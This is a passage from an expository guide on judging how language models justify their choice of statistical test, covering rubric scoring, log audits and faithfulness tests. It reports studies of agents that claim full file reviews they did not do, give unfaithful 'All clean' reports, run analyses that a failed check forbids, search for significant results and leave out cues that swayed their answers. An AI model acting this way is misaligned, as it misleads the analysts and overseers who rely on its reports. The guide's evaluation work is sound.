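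In the third reply, the model recommended Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations for tree sales. The table has 14 rows, and the answer key accepts only Kendall's. Zhu and colleagues mistakenly print a question about education and occupation with this reply, so a marker can assess the choice of methods but not the choice of columns.

| Statement | Mark |
|---|---|
| The number of trees sold and the sales figures are quantitative | True, and it leads to correlation methods |
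| All three methods suit two quantitative variables | True, but it does not help to choose among them |
| No mention of the 14 rows | Omitted: the key's deciding condition |
| No mention of normality | Omitted: it matters for Pearson's test in a small sample |

The model's justification contains no false statements, but it fails because it stops after identifying the type of data. As the section on answer keys explained, the case for excluding Pearson's correlation is weak, and a better key might accept all three methods. The model's choice would then be correct, but its justification would still be unsound because it doesn't address whether the data were normal.

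### Four outcomes

The tree example shows why the method and the justification need separate scores. A revised key can change one without changing the other. Together the two scores give four possible outcomes:

| | Sound justification | Unsound justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | The analyst can use the choice and the reasons. Example: Fisher's exact test because the smallest expected count is 2.35 | The choice is usable but the reasons are not. Example: crop production in Nigeria and China |
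| Wrong method | The model named a different method from the one its reasons support, or the key is wrong | The analyst should reject both. Example: heights and weights of Pokémon |

A correct method with an unsound justification is the hardest outcome to detect, because an accuracy score counts it as a success. It may also be common. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. The questions came from general benchmarks, including GSM8K and HotpotQA, so the percentages may differ when models choose statistical tests.

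The definition of "flawed" also matters. On GSM8K alone, the average was 55%, whereas Wei and colleagues found flaws in only two of the 50 correct arithmetic solutions they read. The two studies used different standards as well as different models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on a numerical scale, and the paper suggests that the worst model may have had more errors partly because it wrote more. An evaluator should therefore decide what counts as sound before reading any replies, and publish the rule with the results.

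A wrong method with a sound justification should be rare, since sound reasons normally lead to an acceptable method. When it occurs, the marker should first check whether the model made a slip in its final line. If it did not, the answer key may be wrong. McGee and colleagues reviewed the questions that at most one of their 15 models had answered correctly, and found two errors in the answer key of a high-school exam. Good reasons for a supposedly wrong answer are an even better basis for checking the key than widespread failure, because they show which condition is in dispute.

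### What five-point ratings cannot show

Many evaluators rate a whole explanation instead of marking each condition. Shukla and colleagues did this when they tested the free versions of six chatbots in August 2025. All six chose the intended test in all 20 scenarios. Experts rated the explanations from 1 to 5 in five areas: clarity, identification of the necessary assumptions, teaching value, approach to the problem, and statistical reasoning. The table shows the average over the six chatbots for some of the tests:

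| Intended test | Clarity | Assumptions | Statistical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 4.50 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Chi-square test | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Pearson's correlation | 4.50 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Linear regression | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| Ordered logistic regression | 4.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Poisson regression | 4.33 | 3.33 | 3.16 |

The experts gave their lowest rating for assumptions, 3.00, to the explanations of ordered logistic regression, and their lowest for reasoning, 3.16, to those of Poisson regression. They found the explanations of ordered logistic regression as clear as those of the chi-square test. The ratings for ordered logistic regression average about 4.1 across all five areas, which looks good but hides the poor rating for assumptions. Clear writing evidently doesn't show whether a chatbot has identified the conditions.

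The rating for assumptions is the closest to a score for each condition, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Ordered logistic regression analyses outcomes such as mild, moderate and severe. In its usual form, it assumes that each explanatory variable has the same effect on the odds at every step of the scale. A chatbot could receive a 3 because it omitted this assumption, described it wrongly, or stated it correctly but left out others. Each case would require a different response from an analyst. The rating also concerns which assumptions the chatbot identified, so it doesn't necessarily show whether the data in the scenario met them.

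The evidence for differences between chatbots is weaker than the evidence for differences between tests. These data give little reason to think that any of the six chatbots is better at statistical reasoning than another (p = 0.60). Average scores for statistical reasoning ranged from 3.75 for ChatGPT to 4.20 for Claude and Le Chat. Only clarity came close to a significant difference between chatbots (p = 0.05).

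The perfect accuracy also needs care. Shukla and colleagues asked every chatbot for the name of the test and "a brief rationale". There was no arm without a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether the request affected the choice. Nor does a score of 20 out of 20 prove that a chatbot makes no errors. The highest error rate e that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies:

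(1 − e)^20 = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So a chatbot that chose the wrong test in almost 14% of similar scenarios could still have passed. Pooling all 120 answers would not solve this, because the six chatbots answered the same 20 scenarios. Shukla and colleagues conclude that chatbots have become dependable for this kind of consultation, but 20 clearly worded scenarios can't support a claim that strong.

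Ratings of coherence have a similar weakness. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. A model judge compared each explanation with a worked solution, and separately marked whether the final answer followed from the reasoning. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

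| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The irrelevant passage made the reasoning much less accurate but hardly less coherent. A marker who checked only for coherence would have noticed almost no difference. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points on average, but it did not detectably reduce the harm from the passage.

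People who describe their data to a model also include irrelevant details. An evaluator could add to the scooter question that the children's ages are skewed. The test of riding against knee pain does not use age, so a sound justification would not reject the chi-square test because of the skew. A model that did so would fail for adding a false condition, even if its argument was coherent.

Broad categories cause the same difficulty in longer analyses. *StatABench* uses a model judge to score reports on its open tasks for structure, method, practicality and interpretation, with equal weight. The method score combines rigour with innovation, depth of analysis and the use of real data. This may be reasonable for a modelling contest, but a well-organised and original report could score well even if its main test treated paired data as independent.

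### Grades that separate knowing from applying

Staudt used a more informative scale for the scooter survey. The seven models received the same data and the same instruction to reason step by step. Staudt then graded each reply on 12 criteria, including the choice of test, the sample size, the expected counts and the check of the test's conditions:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Correct and correctly applied |
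| B | Correct, with minor errors in application |
| C | Correct in principle, but affected by an earlier error |
| D | Correct in principle, with substantial errors in application |
| E | Shows theoretical understanding but does not apply it meaningfully |
| F | Wrong in theory |
| G | Not addressed |

A model that gives the rule about expected counts but never calculates them would get an E, and one that misidentifies what the rule is about would get an F. On a five-point scale, both might receive a 2. A grade of C, like judging a consequence by the stated value, avoids counting one early mistake several times.

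All seven models received an A for choosing the chi-square test, but their grades on the steps that support this choice were very different:

| Criterion | ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Scout | Apertus 8b | Phi 4 | Qwen 3.5 9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | A | A | A | A | A |
| Sample size | A | G | G | G | G |
| Expected counts | A | G | G | C | E |
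| Check of conditions | A | G | G | G | G |
| Evaluation of the result | A | F | C | A | C |

Only the three leading commercial models checked the conditions. The other four, which were smaller or freely downloadable, chose the right test without doing so. Phi 4's answer shows how this can mislead a reader. It used the wrong number of children, calculated expected counts from an incorrect table and did not check whether they were large enough. But its conclusion followed from its own figures, and it received an A for evaluating the result.

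The instruction to reason step by step was not enough to make these four models check the conditions. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it required a choice of test and hypotheses, the calculation, a summary of the statistics, and an interpretation, but no separate check of conditions. Since every model received the same prompt, the experiment can't show whether the smaller models would have done better with a table to fill in, or worse without the instruction.

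The grades also have weaknesses. Staudt gave four models a G for the sample size, which should mean that they did not address it, but describes their values as incorrect, so a D or an F would have fitted the scale better. Staudt also gives the check of conditions a single grade and mentions only the minimum expected count when describing it, so an A doesn't show that a model considered whether the children were independent of each other. The reply about Nigeria and China would be hard to grade because the model stated a false value for normality and was also wrong about which tests require it. Separate marks for the value and consequence of each condition would record both errors.

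## Checking the stated reasoning against the analysis that was run

One of the StatQA replies in the previous section cited the result of a Shapiro–Wilk test that the model could not have run, because it had no data. Many models can now run code, and the software around them usually logs every command and its output. A marker with the log can see whether the model ran each check it mentions, what the result was, and whether the choice of test agrees with that result.

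An agent is a model that runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Its final report can differ a good deal from its log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though reading one line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The task was not statistical, but the results are a good reason not to accept "I checked the expected counts" without seeing the counts.

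### A short audit

The audit needs the full log, not the model's summary of it.

1. Copy each factual claim from the justification into its own row. Include numbers, conditions and actions such as "I tested for normality".
2. Find the line of code that could have produced each claim. Confirm that it used the right rows, columns and groups.
3. Copy the output next to the claim, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or without output.
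4. For each check, write down what its result implies for the choice of test, and compare this with the test that the model reported.
5. List every other test in the log, including those that the report leaves out.

Suppose a model analyses the scooter table with 34 children in R and recommends the chi-square test. The audit might look like this:

| Claim | Code in the log | Output | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
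| The survey covers 34 children | `table(ride, pain)` | 4, 14, 1, 15 | Supported |
| The expected counts are large enough | `chisq.test(tab)$expected` | 2.65, 15.35, 2.35, 13.65 | Contradicted |
| Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.41 | `fisher.test(tab)` | 0.34 | Contradicted |
| The children answered independently | None | None | Without output: ask the researchers |

The log does contain 0.41, but as the p-value of the chi-square test with Yates' correction. This kind of mistake seems to be common. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Just searching the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these, so the marker has to check which command produced it.

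A report can also cite real output that doesn't fully support its claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All clean" based on a line that showed only that the run had completed. Similarly, the chi-square test in this example would run, but R would print a warning that the approximation may be incorrect. A justification that omits this warning leaves out the fact that should decide the choice of test.

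A claim without output may still be true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a cautious automatic checker, and human readers could trace more than half of the claims it failed to confirm. In the scooter survey, no code could show whether friends filled in the questionnaire together. An analyst can ask another model to do the audit, but it may raise many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which model reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical workflows almost every time but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

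### P-Bench: noticing a problem and ignoring it

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reach valid results when they choose and run the analysis themselves. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The agent gets a research question, a description of the study and a data file, but no hint about the method. It writes R code, reads the output and returns a method, a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The hidden answer key contains the p-value and decision from a logged run of the reference analysis. Experts reviewed every task.

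The 222 hard tasks either need a method that is complicated to set up, such as Cox regression for survival times, or contain deliberately damaged data. The other 203 are easy. The benchmark covers 17 kinds of method, and none accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by always running the same test.

In the lead example, the question is whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity, the share of the sample that is cancer cells. A few extreme points dominate the data. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, pointed out these outliers but still fitted an ordinary linear regression, and reported a highly significant relationship. Spearman's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, shows no significant relationship. On the four questions for scoring a condition, GPT-5.4 named the right condition and described the data correctly,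 but its choice of method did not follow from them. A reader who saw only the remark about outliers might have thought the analysis was careful.

### Comparing p-values on the z scale

Miao and colleagues score each run in two ways. The lenient score asks only whether the decision matches the key. The strict score also requires the p-value to be close to the key's, after converting both to z-scores:

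z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula converts a p-value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from zero beyond which the two tails of a normal curve have a total area of p. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96. The conversion does not assume that the data are normal. It is useful because equal gaps between p-values can reflect very different gaps in strength of evidence. P-values of 0.5 and 0.6 are both weak evidence, while 0.0000000001 is far stronger evidence than 0.1, yet both pairs differ by about 0.1. A run passes the strict score if its decision is right and its z-score is within 0.5 of the key's.

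One of the practice tasks that Miao and colleagues generated for training compares the response times of two groups of web servers. The key uses the Mann–Whitney test, another name for the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, and has p = 0.0184. Welch's t-test, which compares averages without assuming equal variances, gives p = 0.0712:

z(0.0184) = 2.36, z(0.0712) = 1.80, difference = 0.55

The t-test fails both criteria, since it also leads to the opposite decision. A run would pass only if it reported a p-value between about 0.004 and 0.05.

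GPT-5.4 had these average scores over three runs of each task:

| Tasks | Right decision | Right decision, z within 0.5 | Right decision, z within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.9% | 64.7% | 72.6% |
| Hard | 58.3% | 30.5% | 38.4% |

On hard tasks, barely half of its correct decisions came with a p-value close to the key's.

### Luck and defensible alternatives

Guessing would get a decision with two possible answers right about half the time, so GPT-5.4's 58.3% on the hard tasks is weak evidence of skill. Among the runs that failed the strict score, the decision was right in only 40% of the hard cases, which is below chance, compared with 80% of the easy ones. The hard tasks contain traps that push an obvious method towards the wrong decision, which may explain the 40%. The 80% suggests that many strict failures on easy tasks were small differences in the analysis rather than serious mistakes.

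The strict score can also penalize a defensible choice. In one P-Bench task, the question is whether therapy by phone reduces depression among older people in India who live alone. The stated alternative hypothesis is that it *reduces* depression, which would justify a one-sided test, but the key's p-value of 0.876 is two-sided. An agent that fitted the same model and ran a one-sided test would report half of that, 0.438. The corresponding z-scores, 0.16 and 0.78, differ by 0.62, so the run would fail the strict score even though the decision is the same.

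Very small p-values cause a similar problem. When Miao and colleagues trained their own model, they treated all z-scores above 5 as equal, but their formula for the strict score has no such limit. The z-scores for p-values of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹² differ by about 0.7, which no analyst would care about.

A defensible alternative can even change the decision. The practice task about web servers concerns the whole distribution of response times, which favours the Mann–Whitney test. A question about averages could justify a t-test instead, as with the hospital costs discussed earlier.

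In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate, and collected 4,946 analyses. A model then read each full transcript and rejected runs with invented results or clear errors in method. The 67% that passed still led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. For a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied. A p-value that differs from the answer key therefore doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, but it is a reason to read the log.

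An answer that uses the wrong test can also pass under the strict score. For the 34-child scooter table, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.34 and the uncorrected chi-square test gives p = 0.19. Their z-scores are 0.95 and 1.31, and neither test rejects the null hypothesis. A P-Bench key based on Fisher's test would accept the chi-square result, even though the conventional rule excludes that test when an expected count is as low as 2.35. Miao and colleagues chose not to score the method directly because several methods may be acceptable for one task. An answer key that records the conditions that decide which methods are acceptable can handle both problems, but it takes more work to write.

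### What training on condition checks did

An experiment in the same paper bears on the advice to make a model check conditions first. Miao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate five-step analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The steps were a first look at the data, a closer look at distributions and missing values, a check of the method's assumptions, choosing and running the method, and a conclusion. The researchers kept only the 3,851 analyses (84%) that reached the right decision.

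The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each practice task eight times, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score depended almost entirely on the p-value:

reward = 0.9 × exp(−|difference in z|) + 0.1 if the decision is right

Replies without reasoning, code and a readable answer got nothing. With this formula, Welch's t-test on the web servers would have earned 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52 despite its wrong decision. The finished model is called Fisher-R1. Its percentages on P-Bench, with each stage added or left out, were:

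| Training | Easy: right decision | Easy: strict | Hard: right decision | Hard: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Imitation only | 51.6 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement only | 81.6 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 25.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |

The share of right decisions on easy tasks fell by 9.8 points after imitation of the five steps. This fall could be due to chance, since the standard deviations over the three runs were 8.5 and 6.1 points, which gives a standard error of √(8.5²/3 + 6.1²/3) = 6.0 points for the difference. The later rise to 87.0% is far too large to be chance. Imitation still helped as preparation, because reinforcement worked better after it than without it.

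The result suggests that a model can learn the form of a careful analysis without becoming more accurate. It is only indirect evidence about prompting, because training changes the model, whereas prompting relies on what an existing model already knows. A large current model may also be much better at carrying out the five steps than a 7-billion-parameter one. The training prompt in every arm required written reasoning before each piece of code, so the experiment did not compare training with and without it. The higher accuracy also does not show that Fisher-R1's justifications are sound, because the reward did not depend on the content of the reasons.

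Much of the improvement had little to do with choosing a method. Miao and colleagues examined one run of every task by the original model and by the finished model of the same size. Operational failures fell from 185 to 36, and errors in selecting a method fell from 50 to 29. The original model may have had more trouble with methods than these figures show, since a run that breaks down early never reaches the choice of test. Of the finished model's 213 remaining failures, 78 came from misspecifying the statistical model or design (including the 29 wrong methods) and 65 from mishandling damaged data. None was purely a calculation error. The rows, columns and settings used in a test therefore deserve more attention in the audit than its arithmetic.

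Training on StatQA's questions raised the 7B model's score for decisions on easy tasks from 61.4% to 70.1% but lowered the 14B version's from 78.5% to 75.4%, so high scores on StatQA may not carry over to analysing real data. Supplying the three most relevant pages of R documentation raised the larger model's score to 84.1% but lowered the smaller one's to 56.7%. R documentation differs from a list of conditions, but here too the larger model made better use of the extra text.

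### Losses when a model must use tools

*StatABench* includes knowledge questions, which a model can answer from what it knows, and practical questions, which require it to pick and run one of 35 statistical functions. Every model, including GPT-5.1, scored lower on the practical questions. GPT-4o-mini's results imply a score of about 60% on the 206 knowledge questions, compared with 26% on the 198 practical ones. The two sets contain different questions, so tool use doesn't account for the whole gap.

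The paper also classifies 38 practical questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and another model got right:

| Failure | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing function | 19 | Looking for outliers when the question needed Mood's test for variances |
| Format or execution | 10 | A wrongly specified parameter |
| Wrong conclusion from a correct run | 9 | Misreading a p-value |

The nine wrong conclusions are the easiest errors to catch in an audit, because the correct output is already in the log. The 19 wrong functions are harder to interpret. The main text counts them as statistical errors, but a note in the appendix groups them with the execution errors and attributes them to the rigid software around the model. An agent that looks for outliers instead of comparing variances may have misunderstood the question or picked the wrong name from a list. Its written reason would help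 show which of these happened.

### When a check fails and the analysis continues

Newer models make the same kind of error that GPT-5.4 made in its regression on the tumour data. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks from industrial quality control, where explicit rules state which check an analysis depends on. For example, an engineer should not calculate how well a production process meets its specification until a control chart has shown that the process is stable.

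The tasks work like matched pairs, in which one version of the data passes a check and the other fails it at the same point in the analysis. Agents took the right next step in 92% of cases when the check passed but in only 19% when it failed. In 272 of the cases where the check failed, the agent reported the result correctly, but in 201 of these it still took the wrong step. In the log, the forbidden analysis usually comes after the failed result. A marker who confirmed only that the agent ran the check and reported it accurately would have given these 201 cases full marks.

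The 19% overstates the harm because Peng and colleagues counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the report later discarded it. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% (interval 31% to 61%) of those that reached a failed check relied on the invalid evidence. That is still a high rate for errors that the agent's own output would have revealed.

Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counts as finishing the task raised its accuracy after failed checks from 23% to 79% but lowered its accuracy after passed checks from 82% to 67%. In a smaller experiment, stating the rules raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy after failed checks by 25 points, with almost no loss after passed checks. The same rules lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after passed checks by 42 points. An evaluator who tested only cases with failed checks would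 have missed these losses.

Results were much better on a set of genetics tasks, where three OpenAI models made the right decision after 62 of 72 failed checks. Nine of the ten errors again came after the model had computed the result correctly. The prompt stated what to do if a check failed. When Peng and colleagues gave only the thresholds, correct decisions on one check fell from four out of six to none, although a second group of tasks was unaffected. The samples are very small, but the drop is some reason to keep the consequences column in a table of conditions.

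### Tests that the report leaves out

An analysis can pass every row of the audit and still have a misleading p-value, because the agent may have chosen the test after seeing several results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. The prompt encouraged the agents to search for a result, so the rates should be lower for an analyst who asks one specific question.

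The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the agent's choice responds to the result. If there is no effect, a valid test produces a p-value of t or less with probability t. Among the cases in which the agent picks that test, Bayes' rule gives:

P(p ≤ t | picked) = t × P(picked | p ≤ t) / P(picked) = λt

The ratio λ is how often the agent picks the test when its p-value is as small as the one reported, divided by how often it picks the test overall. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 after adjusting for this selection. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate λ by resetting the agent and rerunning it on many subsamples of the data. This requires many runs, and it wouldn't work with human analysts because they can't forget what they have seen.

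The agents' statements about their restraint were not a reliable sign of it. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The fifth step of the audit, listing every test in the log, at least shows how many results the agent obtained before it settled on one. Preventing the search takes less work than auditing it, and the usual advice is to fix the analysis before opening the data. An analyst who wants the model's advice on the test can describe the design and variables first and upload the outcome values only after the choice is fixed.

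## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the choice

An audit can confirm that a model calculated the smallest expected count in the scooter survey, got 9.7 and reported it correctly. It can't show what the model would have chosen if the count had been 2. If the model recommends the chi-square test for any two-by-two table, the expected count wasn't the reason for its choice, even if the justification it gives is sound.

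Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post-hoc if the model had already settled on its conclusion before writing it, which can happen even when the reasons come first. Reading the text more closely won't reveal this, so evaluators change something and see whether the choice changes too. There are four common ways to do so, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

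| Test | What the evaluator does | Access needed | Replies per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Changes one condition in the question | Ordinary chat | At least 2 |
| Planted cue | Adds a remark that should not decide the method | Ordinary chat | At least 2 |
| Cut or altered reasoning | Shortens or edits what the model wrote | A model whose reasoning the evaluator can edit | One per cut or edit |
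| Resampling | Lets the model continue many times from each step | The same | Often 1,000 or more |

Each test can expose some kinds of unfaithful reasoning, but none can prove that a justification is faithful. Lanham and colleagues say that they had no separate way to find out how the model really reached its answers.

### When the model already has an answer

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's first inclination affects its written reasoning. They tested three small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Before any reasoning, they recorded the probability P that the model gave to each of the n answers, and measured how undecided it was by the normalised entropy:

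H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ / log n

H is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 if it gives every answer the same probability. A model that gave 90% to the chi-square test and 10% to Fisher's exact test would score 0.47, and one that gave them 60% and 40% would score 0.97.

On everyday-knowledge questions, the more certain Mistral-7B was at the start, the more often its reasoning supported the answer it already favoured. When it was more certain, it also wrote less and gave fewer reasons against the other answers. That is natural when the first answer is right, but the model also tended to keep wrong answers it was confident in. So if a model justifies its choice of statistical test without ruling out any alternative, it may not have seriously considered one.

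Certainty also affected whether the models used the reasoning they were given. Wan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B reasoning from another model, OLMo2-7B, that supported a different answer from Mistral's own. Mistral followed it in 83% of cases when it had been unsure of its answer and in 51% when it had been sure.

Step-by-step prompting can help more when the model is also given the facts needed to answer the question. On one set of yes/no questions, supplying those facts raised the gain from step-by-step prompting from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, though OLMo's gain fell from 3.5 to 2.6. This gives some support to combining rules with a request for steps, which the StatQA experiment did not try. But the models are small and the findings are mostly correlations, so they are weak evidence about how a current model chooses a test.

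### Matched pairs

An evaluator can use a matched pair to test a model's explanation directly. If the stated reason for choosing the chi-square test is that the smallest expected count is 9.7, the evaluator gives the model the small table, in which that count is 2.35. If the reason determined the choice, the model should not choose the chi-square test for this table. The evaluator should start a new chat each time so that the earlier answer isn't in the model's context.

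The evaluator also needs to change a detail that is not among the model's stated reasons. Replacing the scooters with skateboards, for example, should not change the choice of statistical test. If the choice changes anyway, either something outside the stated reasons affected it or the model's answers vary by chance.

Suppose an evaluator makes 50 changes of each kind and gets these results:

| Change | Result | Share | 95% interval |
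|---|---|---|---|
| A condition the model cited | The choice follows in 31 of 50 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| A condition the model did not cite | The choice moves in 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |

In the 31 cases, the model did what its stated reason implied. This is evidence that the reason mattered, but not proof, because the model may have responded to another change, such as the smaller total. The second small scooter table, which has equal groups, can distinguish between the two explanations.

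In the other 19 cases, the model kept its choice although its own reason no longer supported it. If the model still writes in its new justification that the expected counts are large enough, without calculating them, it has probably fitted the reason to the choice. If it miscalculates the new count as 5.2 and keeps the chi-square test for that reason, the justification may be faithful but is statistically unsound.

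How to interpret the 12 changes in method depends on what the evaluator edited. If none of the edits should affect the method, as with the skateboards, the changes were due to an irrelevant detail or to chance. Asking the original questions again shows how often the method changes by chance. If it changed in 4 of 50 repeats, about 8 of the 12 changes would remain to be explained. But if the evaluator had switched to a before-and-after design, the model would be correct to switch to McNemar's test. Its original justification would then have left out a condition that it does use to choose a method.

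The two shares differ by 38 points, with a margin of about 18 points if the two sets of questions are independent. The cited conditions therefore influenced the choice more than the uncited ones. Still, there is a substantial chance that the reason stated in any single justification wasn't decisive.

If both kinds of change use the same 50 original questions, the evaluator should keep the results for each question in order to count how often the model passes both tests. The totals alone only narrow the count to between 19 and 31, because anywhere from all to none of the 12 unwanted changes could fall among the 31 questions on which the choice followed the reason.

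If a model correctly recommends Fisher's exact test for both the large and the small scooter table, the evaluator should leave that case out of the 50 or use a pair of tables that share no acceptable test.

### Planted cues

A matched pair is two versions of a problem that differ in a fact that should affect the choice of method. The evaluator can also plant an irrelevant cue, such as "my supervisor prefers a t-test", then check whether the choice shifts towards the method the cue favours and whether the model mentions the cue.

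Suppose a question compares the typical length of stay in two hospital wards, with ten patients in each, and one of the 20 patients stayed for 200 days. Under the answer key, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test is acceptable and the t-test is not, because of the outlier. The evaluator asks the question 20 times without a cue and 20 times with a cue that a supervisor favors the t-test. The model chooses the t-test twice without the cue and 11 times with it, so the cue probably accounts for about nine of the 11. If only three of those 11 replies mention the supervisor, then the cue probably influenced at least six of the replies that don't mention it.

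Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to BIG-Bench Hard prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning gave other explanations without mentioning the bias.

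Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six types of cue in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average, so length is not a sign that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

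Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The cues all pointed to a wrong answer. Each model answered every question without a cue and then with each of the six, which gave 41,832 replies. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. A model judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of cue made a large difference:

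| Cue | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the prompt contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth cue, which moved the suggested answer to the first position, produced too few switches for a comparison. The professor cue most resembles the supervisor in the hospital example, and the models' explanations left out the professor's influence in almost half the cases.

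Young's rate of mention for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Because the rate depends on the cues and marking rules as well as the model, we can't apply a rate from one test to a different test.

Whether the evaluator reads the working or the final answer matters even more. In a rougher keyword count, the models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0% of its working and never in its answers. Part of this gap may be due to the prompt, which asked the models to select an answer and not to explain it. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that the models acknowledged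 the cue in neither place in 11.8% of cue-following cases. An analyst who uses a model with hidden reasoning can check only the final answer and perhaps a summary, so an omission there doesn't show that the full reasoning left out the cue.

Supervisors are often right, so an evaluator should also plant cues that favour an acceptable method. In the hospital example, the cue could be a supervisor's preference for the Wilcoxon test. A model may acknowledge such cues less often than misleading ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

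Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During that run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Cutting short or altering the reasoning

The evaluator can also keep the question the same and change the model's reasoning. Suppose a model reasoning about the scooter survey describes the two variables, calculates the expected counts and then names the chi-square test. If the evaluator cuts the reasoning off before the calculation and the model still names the same test, the model did not need the written calculation. Alternatively, the evaluator can change the expected count of 9.7 to 2.7 and let the model continue. A model that relies on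 this number should reject the chi-square test.

Lanham and colleagues developed these tests in 2023 with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning per question, usually three to six sentences long, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for its answer each time. In a second experiment, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and since 6% was not among the choices, it picked 4.67%.

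The scores below summarise how often cutting or altering the reasoning changed the answer. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed:

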